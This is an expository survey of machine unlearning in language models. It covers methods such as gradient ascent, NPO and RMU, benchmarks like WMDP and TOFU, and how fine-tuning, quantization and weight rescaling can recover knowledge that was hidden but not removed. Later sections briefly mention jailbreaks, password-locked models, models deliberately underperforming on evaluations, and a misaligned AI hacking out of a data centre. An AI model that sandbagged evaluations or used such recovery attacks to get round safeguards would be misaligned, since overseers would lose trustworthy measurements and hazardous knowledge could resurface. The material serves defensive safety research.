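# Removing knowledge from a language model's weights: recovery by fine-tuning and quantization as the test

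## Machine unlearning and the problem of hidden knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence or knowledge of chosen data without retraining it from scratch. The idea dates to about 2015, and early work concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Researchers later applied it to large language models, where success is harder to judge because a model can word the same fact in many ways and can also decline to answer. The usual check is to question the unlearned model about the removed material and count the correct answers. A stricter check is to train the model briefly on other facts, or round its weights to fewer bits, and see whether the knowledge comes back.

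### Facts in the weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its weights, the numbers inside this function, determine those probabilities. Meta's Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized model, has seven billion of them. During pretraining, an optimizer goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. It does this by lowering the loss, −log p(y|x), where x is the text so far and y is the token that actually came next. If the model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with the right names, many weights together give those names a high probability, and the same weights also serve for grammar and for unrelated facts. Because training doesn't store each fact in its own location, a fact can't be deleted like a row in a database.

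Fine-tuning is the same procedure, run briefly on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It can teach new facts. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B for five passes over question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors, and the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Fine-tuning can also suppress an existing association. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tracked the words that Llama-2-7B predicted after "Harry Potter studies" while they tuned the model away from the novels. The probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to 0.08 after 80 steps and to zero, to four decimal places, after 120, while that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. These figures describe the model's output for one prompt, and do not show what happened to the weights that used to favour "magic".

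### Why remove knowledge, and why not simply retrain

The first motive for unlearning was to remove personal data. Language models can reproduce private details from their training text, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people rights to have their data deleted. Maini and colleagues consider a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about it. Another motive is copyright, since authors and programmers have sued AI companies over the use of their work in training, and they have a concrete complaint when a model recites a novel.

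Hazardous knowledge raises a different concern, which is what a reader could do with the answer. Developers normally train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer in principle, because a model without the knowledge cannot reveal it even when jailbroken. They were thinking mainly of models behind a company's interface, where the provider can run unlearning before serving the model to anyone. When a developer publishes the weights, unlearning has to meet a much higher standard, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune or compress the model, and the developer can neither monitor this nor take the copy back.

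Retraining without the unwanted data would address all of these concerns most directly, because it would produce a never-exposed model, one never trained on that data. The obstacle is the computation required. Eldan and Russinovich put the pretraining of Llama-2-7B, a small model by present standards, at more than 184,000 GPU-hours, or about 21 years on a single GPU, against roughly one GPU-hour for their unlearning procedure. Deletion requests also keep arriving. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under a rule that allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot handle both in one run. Developers must also find the unwanted text first, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, judge precise filtering of pretraining data impractical at the scale needed. These difficulties have led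 to interest in approximate methods, which start from the original model and alter it.

### The forget set, the retain set and the methods

Every approximate method must specify a forget set, the data or facts to remove, and a retain set, the data or facts on which the model must still perform well. In work on privacy and copyright, the two sets split the training data between them. Work on hazardous capabilities uses the terms more loosely, for curated samples of unwanted and wanted knowledge that need not come from the training data. Li and colleagues, for instance, use biology papers and code documentation as forget sets and general encyclopedia text as the retain set. They withhold the test questions from the unlearning method, so it has to remove a whole field of knowledge using only a limited sample of it.

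Most methods fine-tune the original model on a sum of two terms, one for forgetting and one for retaining, with a coefficient α weighting the retain term. F denotes the average of −log p(y|x) over the forget set and R the same average over the retain set, both of which ordinary training would lower.

**Gradient ascent** raises the loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimizing

loss = −F

Raising F is meant to roughly undo the training that lowered it, but F has no upper limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show on a simple linear classifier that an example still produces a full-size update when its correct answer already has a probability near zero, so the weights keep drifting at a steady pace. In a language model, this drift ends in gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Eldan and Russinovich object that raising F can also damage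 unrelated knowledge. If the forget set contains the line "Hello. My name is Harry," punishing the model for predicting "Harry" damages its grasp of how people introduce themselves, which has nothing to do with the novels.

**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set, to keep the damage in check:

loss = −F + αR

When α is zero, this reduces to gradient ascent. A common variant replaces R with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

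**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** deals with the drift itself. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and it keeps only the worse half: each forget-set answer counts as a rejected one. With p₀ for the original model's probability, the loss is

loss = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

The gradient of this expression is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the ratio p/p₀. At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods take the same step. The factor shrinks as the answer becomes less probable, so an example that the model no longer reproduces stops changing the weights. The constant β sets how soon this happens. When the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the factor is about 0.02 with β at 1 and about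 0.77 with β at 0.1, the value that Lee, Huang and colleagues use. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. NPO remains a standard point of comparison, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) still presents it as a stabilized form of gradient ascent. Researchers usually add a retain term to NPO too.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes a text. Let h(x) be the activations at one chosen layer, h₀(x) the original model's activations there, and v a vector in a random direction:

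loss = ‖h(forget text) − v‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

The layer therefore sends noise to the layers above it on forget text and behaves as before on retain text. One version of the WMDP paper calls the method CUT and uses a more deliberate target, the activations for "You are a novice at" some topic minus those for "You are an expert at" it. That version updates the chosen layer and the two beneath it and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly describes RMU as a controlled disturbance within a narrow window of layers.

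**Training on wrong or substitute answers** uses ordinary fine-tuning with a changed target. Where the true answer is y, the model trains on some other answer ỹ:

loss = average over the forget set of −log p(ỹ|x), usually + αR

The methods in this family differ in where ỹ comes from. Maini and colleagues use a hundred phrasings of "I don't know". Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, rewrite each incorrect option of a multiple-choice question as a plain statement for the model to learn, a method they call random incorrect answer. Eldan and Russinovich try to estimate what a model that had never seen the Harry Potter novels would have predicted. They first train a copy of the model further on the novels and note which next words it comes to favour, since those are the most specific to the books. They also have GPT-4 compile a dictionary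 of about 1,500 names and expressions with neutral replacements, so that "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball". The targets for the original text are the model's own predictions for the neutralized text, corrected using the further-trained copy. This is meant to break the link between the name Harry Potter and magic, since merely renaming the boy would leave the story intact under another name.

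### The benchmarks

TOFU, the benchmark of Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. The task is to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors while keeping the others. Since the authors are invented, the model learns about them only through the experimenter's fine-tuning, and producing a model that was never exposed to the forgotten authors takes only one more fine-tuning run, on the retain set. *ICCU* (2026) still uses the same three splits. However, facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning may respond to unlearning differently from facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones developers usually want to remove.

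The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by Li and colleagues, is a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, used to measure hazardous knowledge indirectly. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material and closely related topics, so that they could be published without giving instructions for causing harm. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, and an unlearning method should bring the model's score close to that while leaving its general knowledge intact.

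MUSE, from Lee, Huang and colleagues, has two collections of real text. One is BBC news articles from after August 2023, and the other is the Harry Potter novels, with fan-written encyclopedia pages about them as the retain set. MUSE tests separately whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. It also covers what a data owner or a company would care about, such as whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses both collections.

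Who's Harry Potter is an unlearning method that also served as an early test case. Eldan and Russinovich prompted Llama-2-7B with sentences from or about the Harry Potter novels and compared its completions before and after unlearning.

### Suppressed or removed

The remaining difficulty is like trying to tell whether a librarian has destroyed a book or only removed its card from the catalogue. In both cases, staff at the desk tell readers that the library doesn't have the book, so the only way to find out is to search the shelves.

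When an unlearned model no longer gives an answer, its weights may have lost the fact, which is removal, or they may still carry it while something in the updated model keeps it from coming out, which is suppression. Deeb and Roger make this distinction and note that most evaluations examine outputs, which reflect how readily a model uses its knowledge and can miss knowledge it still holds. Maini and colleagues had earlier raised the question for a model that always abstains when asked about a given person. A wrong answer is also weak evidence of removal, because the model may give the true name nearly the same probability as the wrong one. Eldan and Russinovich point out that if training lowers the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend, the most likely replacement is "Hermione". Gibberish also proves little, since a model can fail a question because it can no longer write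 proper sentences.

The training objectives do not favour removing knowledge over suppressing it. Gradient ascent, NPO and training on substitute answers all score the model on the probabilities it gives to particular texts, and RMU scores the activations at one layer. None of these losses has a term for information left elsewhere in the weights, so an update that hides a fact can score as well as one that erases it. If anything, the retain term rewards small changes.

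Researchers can partly check for knowledge that a model's output does not reveal. Li and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and took the probes' near-chance scores as a sign that the knowledge was out of reach. Deeb and Roger reply that probes can miss information in the weights that does not show up in the activations, particularly after a method that deliberately scrambles activations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call forgetting "shallow" if it holds in the model's present state but fails when its weights change slightly. They conclude that a test of forgetting has to cover nearby states too, including those that brief further training would reach.

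## Defining removal from the weights

A fixed list of questions can't define removal, because a model may fail every question on the list and still answer one that isn't on it. Deeb and Roger therefore define removal by the weights. If unlearning removes the answer to a question, the weights it leaves should not be predictably different from those it would have left had the answer been different. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), which was 1948 but could have been 1949.

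Suppose two models are trained on the same texts, except that every mention of the founding year reads 1948 for one model and 1949 for the other. A developer applies the same unlearning procedure to both and gives one to an examiner, who may use any method and take any amount of time. The procedure has removed the year if the examiner can do no better than chance at telling which year the model was trained on. The two models may still differ, since training involves random choices such as the order of the examples, but the differences must not depend on the year.

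In symbols, Y is the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If W stands for the weights after unlearning, then

I(W, Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|W)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the weights, and H(Y|W) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, H(Y) is 1 bit. An original model that reliably states the year leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A never-exposed model leaves the whole bit, so the mutual information is zero. Suppose an examiner can name the right year from the weights 90 per cent of the time. A 90:10 guess has an entropy of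 about 0.47 bits, so the weights contain at least 0.53 bits about the year, whatever the model answers when a user asks. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses a related result in the other direction, proving that mutual information limits how accurately an observer can detect the forgotten text's contribution to a model's output probabilities.

Under this definition, wrong answers count as removal only if the choice of wrong answer is unrelated to the right one. A model that answers 1949 because its developer trained it away from 1948 still carries the full bit of information, since an examiner who knows the procedure only has to reverse the answer. The same applies to a model that gives the true option of a multiple-choice question a conspicuously low probability.

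A model's weights can also contain the whole answer while its output shows almost no trace of it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a model that consists of a single number θ, which is also its prediction. Training starts at θ = 0 with one forbidden example, whose label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, followed by many harmless examples labeled 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forbidden example moves θ to 0.1 × Y, and each harmless one then multiplies it by 0.9. After 50 harmless examples, θ is about 0.0005 × Y. The prediction is close to zero for either label, but the sign of θ still gives Y exactly, so the mutual information between θ and Y remains 1 bit. Rounding θ to two decimal places would make it zero in both cases and destroy the information.

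### A rival definition

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a different task, in which a developer names an exact subset of the training data and the result must be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model retrained without it. Certified unlearning builds on this idea.

A model can meet one of the two definitions and fail the other. Suppose a developer must delete one web page that gives the WHO's founding year. A model retrained without the page will still learn the year from other pages, so it meets Yoon and colleagues' definition but fails Deeb and Roger's. A model with random weights meets Deeb and Roger's definition because it contains no founding year, but fails Yoon and colleagues' because it looks nothing like a retrained model. The retraining definition is the natural one for a legal request to delete particular records.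 A definition in terms of the fact fits better when the fact is hazardous, because it matters little which document the model learned it from.

Yoon and colleagues also object that knowledge has no natural boundary. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. They regard this as a policy choice. Deeb and Roger avoid part of this problem by restricting their definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out 1300 as its founding year, but they can't use general knowledge to choose between 1948 and 1949.

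### From the definition to a test

Nobody can calculate I(U(θ), Y) for a real language model, because it would take many training runs with different answers and an examiner able to extract anything that billions of weights contain. Deeb and Roger replace the calculation with a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer chooses a set of independent facts that the model knows, meaning that all the others together with the rest of the training data would not help anyone to guess a given one. A random split then divides these facts into two parts, T and V. The developer must remove both, and the attacker receives the unlearned weights together with T and tries to recover V. The best unlearning procedure, U*, is

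U* = argmin_U max_Attack E_(V,T) [ Accuracy_V ( Attack_T ( U_T∪V(θ) ) ) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- U_T∪V(θ) is the original model's weights after unlearning on all the facts, in T and V alike.
- Attack_T is anything the attacker does to those weights with the help of T. The result is another model.
- Accuracy_V is the share of questions about V that this new model answers correctly.
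- E_(V,T) averages that share over random ways of splitting the facts, so that the score does not depend on one lucky division.
- max_Attack picks the attack that recovers the most.
- argmin_U picks the unlearning procedure for which even that best attack recovers the least.

The attacker can adapt after the developer has chosen a removal procedure, so defeating one known attack does not help if another succeeds.

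The attacker receives T because whatever hides V in the weights probably hides T as well, and training the model to answer questions about T may undo the hiding for both. The facts in T and V are independent, so learning T does not help the model guess V. One of Deeb and Roger's datasets consists of twentieth-century events and their years, and learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help the model date the release of Pac-Man to 1980. Deeb and Roger run one kind of attack, fine-tuning on T, which they call retraining on T, so the accuracy they measure is only a lower bound on the maximum in the formula. The formula also has no term for the model's other abilities, so random weights would score perfectly on it. They address this separately by concentrating on unlearning runs in which the model loses no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on the retain set.

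### What the attacker may do

The formula does not specify what the attacker in "Attack" may do, and researchers have used several versions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) sets out a broad aim: ideally, an unlearned model could not show the unwanted behaviour even after knowledge-extraction attacks, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, or after small amounts of fine-tuning. The versions in which the attacker changes the weights correspond to different real situations.

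Deeb and Roger's formula uses **fine-tuning on other forgotten facts**. This matches an attacker who has the published weights, already knows part of the forbidden subject and wants the rest. Deeb and Roger also use it as a stand-in for attacks that need no knowledge of the forgotten material, such as jailbreaks and steering vectors, which are directions an attacker adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Evaluators can't try every jailbreak, and fine-tuning on T is a more systematic way to check whether any knowledge remains for a jailbreak to reach. They distinguish this from a relearning attack by someone who has the forgotten material and wants a useful model with little training. The relevant measure for that attack is how many training steps or samples it takes.

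**Continuing ordinary training** represents fine-tuning services, through which a company lets customers train its model on their own data without seeing the weights. The company can reject uploads that contain forbidden material, so an attacker must use text that looks harmless. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) formalizes this case by requiring that the training text give no direct information about the test questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can also undo unlearning by accident, for example when a business trains the model to sort its customer emails.

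**Altering the weights with no data** tests what happens in routine deployment. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* examines what this does to unlearned models. The person rounding the weights doesn't need to know the removed subject or intend any harm.

If the mutual information is exactly zero, all three attacks must fail, provided that the attacker's own text is unrelated to the missing answer. Surviving one attack does not guarantee that the model survives the others. For example, a model that still fails to produce the removed knowledge after its weights are rounded may produce it after a few steps of training.

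### Whether the standard asks too much

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) argues for the standard mainly on safety grounds. Unlearning that only makes a model resistant to known jailbreaks stops working once someone finds a new one. Removing the information avoids this weakness.

Roger also worries about AI systems that might work against their developers. He suggests removing virology from early, very capable systems, along with facts about their own situation, such as who runs the laboratory. From systems that don't need them, he would also remove known software vulnerabilities and accounts of how a misaligned AI could gain power. Without virology, a system would find it harder to threaten people with bioweapons. It would also struggle more to hack its way out of a data centre if 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had learned were fake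 and it could not tell which. He adds that evaluators can check for removal fairly easily, even in a model that deliberately underperforms, because fine-tuning on T trains the model to try on questions like those in V.

He does not expect this to work against a radically superintelligent system, which could rediscover what its developers had removed. Removal also doesn't help with information that a user supplies in the prompt, or with knowledge that has both good and bad uses. A model that helps students with hacking competitions has the knowledge to help criminals too. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats dual-use knowledge as a main reason unlearning can't be a complete solution.

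Deeb and Roger concede that the standard may be stricter than safety requires, since a model could in principle resist every jailbreak while its weights still held the dangerous facts. They defend it on the grounds that jailbreak resistance is hard to measure directly and researchers have overestimated it before. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents suppression as the more pragmatic aim, because removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which is difficult at scale and can harm its general usefulness. The objection that the standard is too strict is strongest for a model behind a company's interface, where the provider can monitor users and patch weaknesses, and weakest for published weights.

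A commenter on Roger's post raised a subtler worry, that the test could wrongly count a clean removal as a failure. If everything about Harry Potter were removed perfectly from a model, the cut might leave a hole in the shape of Harry Potter, and a little fine-tuning on the subject might make everything fall into place again. Someone replied that an attacker, or the model itself, might then be able to infer the missing facts from the shape of the hole. Under the definition, the case is fairly clear. If the shape of the hole depends on the facts, the weights still carry information about them. If it doesn't, fine-tuning on some of the facts can't bring back others that are independent of them. The worry is serious for a connected story, where a reader can guess much of the rest from a few chapters.

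### Facts and skills

The test needs facts that don't help predict one another, and many dangerous abilities can't be split into such facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example. Training on any set of programming exercises T would teach something about the exercises in V, so recovered accuracy would not show that the skill had remained in the weights. To test hazardous knowledge, they had to filter the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP, a benchmark of four-choice questions. They removed duplicates and questions that test a skill, such as working out which input makes a piece of code return a given value. The filter was deliberately aggressive and left 785 of 3,260 questions, so the test covers only a selected part of the benchmark.

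Roger thinks the approach can extend further, because most skills rest on knowledge that a developer could remove. For example, writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and current models could not work out recursion from scratch. A commenter on the post replied that models may store arbitrary facts and learned skills in different kinds of circuits, so methods that work on one may not work on the other.

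A model may also keep general skills it learned from the data it was meant to forget. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on worked solutions to mathematical problems. Its developer could make it fail those exact problems without removing the general reasoning ability it gained from them. Questions about individual facts would not reveal this, so Yoon and colleagues propose comparing the model's wider mathematical ability with that of a retrained model.

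### What a recovery proves

If the facts are independent, a successful attack is strong evidence that unlearning only hid the knowledge. Fine-tuning computes new weights from the existing weights and the attacker's data, and no computation can create information about V that is missing from its inputs. When T contains nothing about V, the recovered answers must have come from the existing weights. Recovery by rounding is even clearer evidence, because rounding uses no text.

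The fine-tuning test assumes that the training questions don't help a model answer the held-out questions, and this assumption can fail in unexpected ways. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on up to 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have known about the invented authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly on questions outside the training set. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions contain patterns that help a model guess. Recovered accuracy is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds what a never-exposed model gains from the same training.

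### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because the definition covers every possible attack and an evaluator can only try a few. Low accuracy on V after an attack can also have causes other than removal.

The model might hide each fact separately. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that current methods add a single mechanism that blocks all the forgotten facts, and that fine-tuning on some of them disables it for the rest. If a method instead blocked each fact in a different part of the network, training on T would leave the blocks on V in place, and Deeb and Roger expect that their test might then miss knowledge still in the weights. To approximate this, they taught a model random people's birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, with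 other people's birth years as the retain set. The model had to tell people apart to hide the right birth years, and its accuracy was 35 per cent on the forgotten ones and 82 per cent on the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 83 per cent. This is reassuring, although Deeb and Roger caution that hiding produced this way may not resemble hiding that arises naturally.

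A commenter on Roger's post raised a more troubling possibility. A developer might train a model to answer dangerous questions only when the prompt contains a password, and also to resist fine-tuning. An attacker without the password would recover nothing, so the model would pass the test. By the definition, it would still contain the information, since someone able to try every password would eventually find it. The commenter thought this danger unlikely, because existing methods for resisting fine-tuning fail once the attacker changes the learning rate or uses LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence of removal the harder the attacker tried.

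Weights can also be slow to train for reasons unrelated to what they contain. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the products and the model's outputs unchanged, but it alters how far each training step moves the weights. Rosati and colleagues applied this rescaling to two published versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text with hazardous biology filtered out. As released, the unfiltered model needed a median of 125 training steps to reach 60 per cent accuracy on the attacker's training questions, and the filtered one needed 150. After rescaling, the unfiltered model needed 225, although it had lost no knowledge. They did three runs per model with one simple optimizer, and a different optimizer might reduce the effect. The results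 still show that slow relearning alone is poor evidence of missing information.

General damage can also look like successful unlearning, because a collapsed model can appear to resist an attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacks 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and separates those that changed mainly on the forgotten subject from those that degraded across the board. Researchers can avoid relying on attacks only in much simpler systems. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies small two-layer networks in which researchers can inspect the encoded knowledge directly and see whether unlearning removed it.

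Even a complete removal would not guarantee slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues prove this with another tiny model, which predicts a × X, where X is +1 or −1 and the correct answer Y equals X. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it always predicts zero and its output has no mutual information with the answer. The training loss is ½(a − 1)², and one gradient step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, which makes every prediction correct. Relearning is this fast because the input is already in a form from which the answer is easy to learn. The same may be true for an attacker who has the forbidden text and wants to train a model on it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that any guarantee against this attacker must also limit how quickly training can change the model.

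## What recovered accuracy should be compared with

An unlearned model might answer 30 per cent of the questions about forgotten facts before an attack and 55 per cent afterwards. The attack could have recovered the knowledge, but the rise could also have several other causes. If the attack data contain some of the answers, the model may have learned them during the attack. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions can improve a model's guesses, as Feng and colleagues found with Phi-1.5. It can also teach a model to reply with the single letter the scoring program accepts instead of a paragraph. If unlearning damaged the model in general, further training may repair it and raise its scores on every subject, including the forgotten one.

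Evaluators try to separate these explanations by comparing the attacked model with a baseline, and four are in use.

| Baseline | What a higher score than the baseline rules out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (25 per cent with four options) | Blind guessing | Informed guessing, and answers learned from the attack data |
| The unlearned model before the attack | A score that merely reflects knowledge unlearning never suppressed | Every explanation listed above |
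| The original model after the same attack | Nothing, because this baseline is a ceiling: it gives the score the attack reaches when all the knowledge is present | How much of either score comes from guessing |
| The never-exposed model after the same attack | Answers learned from the attack data, better guessing, a newly learned format and repaired general ability | Whether a low score reflects removal or damage |

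### Chance and the score before the attack

Chance is the simplest baseline because it needs no second model. It is too low when a model without the facts can score above it by eliminating options from general knowledge or picking up on patterns in the wording of the questions.

Comparing recovered accuracy with the score before the attack gives the gain in points. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* measures relearning this way on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Accuracy rose by 27 points for RMU and 30 for a variant called Adaptive-RMU. Models with widespread damage gained little. So did models that the unlearning method had barely changed, because they had lost nothing that an attack could restore. A small gain can therefore occur even when the method does nothing.

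In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied selective pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that matter mainly for the forget set, to Qwen2.5-14B. The model scored 51.5 per cent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after unlearning and 51.3 per cent after fine-tuning on the retain set. Judged by the gain, the pruned model resisted this attack perfectly, but it did so because pruning had suppressed so little. The original model scored 58.1 per cent after the same fine-tuning, so the pruned one still had 88 per cent of that accuracy.

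### Recovery rate and excess recovery

Deeb and Roger use the original model as their baseline and define

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same attack

Both models must go through the attack, because fine-tuning can also change the original model's score, by teaching it the format or by disturbing what it knows. A recovery rate of 100 per cent means that unlearning made no lasting difference. Low values are harder to interpret, since a model that knows none of the facts still gets some questions right. Subtracting the never-exposed model's score corrects for this:

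excess recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack − accuracy of the never-exposed model after the same attack

In a made-up example, the original model scores 90 per cent after the attack, the never-exposed model 31 per cent and the unlearned model 80 per cent. The recovery rate is 80/90, or 89 per cent, and the excess recovery is 80 − 31 = 49 points. The largest possible excess is 90 − 31 = 59 points, because the never-exposed model scores 31 per cent without any of the knowledge. The attack has therefore recovered 49/59, or 83 per cent, of the gap between the original and never-exposed models.

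If unlearning worked perfectly and the unlearned model also scored 31 per cent, the excess recovery would be zero, but the recovery rate would still be 31/90, or 34 per cent. Someone who saw only the recovery rate might conclude that a third of the knowledge had survived. A floor of 31 per cent is realistic, since Deeb and Roger measured 31.2 per cent when they ran their attack on a model that had never learned the invented birthdays in the test.

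Deeb and Roger test 157 held-out questions in each of two runs and estimate that the resulting average is uncertain by at most about 5.5 points. The difference between two such averages is less certain, so a five-point gap could easily be noise.

### Attacking a never-exposed model

Chen and colleagues made a never-exposed model for TOFU from Llama-3.2-1B and ran the same three attacks on it as on their unlearned models, training it on retain data, on forget data and on a mixture. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from its first few words. The never-exposed model scored 0.064 at the start and between 0.063 and 0.081 after the attacks. The RMU model started at 0.105 and rose to 0.41, 0.42 and 0.74. Even the attacks that used forget data barely raised the never-exposed model's score, so almost all of the RMU model's rise must have come from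 knowledge still in its weights.

The baseline matters most when the attack data contain the answers, because then every model will learn them eventually and only the speed can differ. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses this kind of attack, training unlearned versions of Llama-2 on the TOFU forget set itself. The retrained model relearned most slowly, followed by the model unlearned with DareU, the method the paper proposes. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know" answers relearned quickly. Without the retrained model, the results would show only that DareU slows relearning more than the other methods do. Deeb and Roger make the same point about relearning time in general. They argue that the number of steps needed to recover knowledge does not show whether it was hidden or gone unless there is a reliable baseline for how long learning it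 afresh would take.

An evaluator can also count correct answers that the attack data supplied separately from those that show other knowledge returning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) makes this distinction. On one topic, Salem, the unlearned model answered none of 20 questions correctly before the attack, and the attack recovered little beyond the facts it had supplied.

A single score taken at the end of an attack depends on when the experimenter stops. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by plotting the never-exposed model's extraction strength throughout the attack and treating the whole curve as the target. The unlearned models first forget a tenth of TOFU, then train on a random tenth of what they forgot. The never-exposed model's curve stays low throughout. NPO stays close to it when combined with the paper's update rule, which adjusts all the entries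 of a weight matrix together instead of one by one. RMU with ordinary updates rebounds sharply. The never-exposed model's curve also shows how much a model learns from the attack data at each stage, which a flat line at chance would not show.

### When a never-exposed model relearns faster

Unlearned models sometimes relearn more slowly than models that never saw the forgotten data. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) used several unlearning methods to make an image generator trained on handwritten digits forget the digit 1, and one trained on celebrity faces forget faces labelled male. They then trained each unlearned model on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and measured how much the share of forgotten images in its output changed. The ratio of this change to the change in a model retrained without the forgotten images is 1 when the two relearn equally.

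The ratio ranged from 0 to 0.32 for the digits and from 1.33 to 1.53 for the faces. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the models had unlearned the digit but still encoded the faces in their weights. The conclusion about the faces follows from the comparison, although each figure comes from one run and 128 generated images. The conclusion about the digit is less secure. If a model resists the digit 1 more than a never-exposed model does, unlearning may have pushed it away from the digit without erasing the knowledge. A negative excess recovery is therefore not a better result than zero, since the model still differs from one that was never exposed. The ratio of 0 came from gradient ascent, which had already ruined the generator and made its images unrecognizable.

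### Repaired general ability

The opposite problem arises when an attack happens to repair a damaged model. Chen and colleagues' gradient-ascent model scored 0.20 on TOFU's measure of general usefulness, against 0.60 for the never-exposed model. Training on retain data brought its score back to 0.60 and also raised its extraction strength from 0.086 to 0.284. These two rises alone can't show whether the forgotten answers came back or the model merely became able to write sentences again. After the same training, the never-exposed model was equally useful but had an extraction strength of 0.063, so general ability can't account for the difference.

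An evaluator who has no model trained without the removed knowledge can at least test general ability before and after the attack. A small replication did this with six published unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The experimenter fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and tested them on WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU, a broad four-choice exam. The original model scored 73 per cent on the biology questions.

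After training on mathematics exercises, the version unlearned by gradient difference rose from 26 to 54 per cent on biology and from 25 to 55 per cent on MMLU. This model had been guessing at everything, and the training restored its general ability to answer questions. The RMU version rose from 28 to 70 per cent on biology while its MMLU score fell from 63 to 59. This is much better evidence of hidden knowledge, because mathematics exercises do not teach biology and the model's general ability did not improve.

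In a separate attack from the same replication, the experimenter erased a direction from the activations of two RMU-type models and read their explanations for a sample of the questions whose answers had changed. Only 40 per cent of the explanations from one model and 47 per cent from the other supported the correct option. Many of the rest contradicted it or were incoherent. The samples were small, and some of the newly correct answers must have been luck. Even for questions the models had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63 per cent of the explanations supported the correct option, so unlearning itself had caused much of the incoherence.

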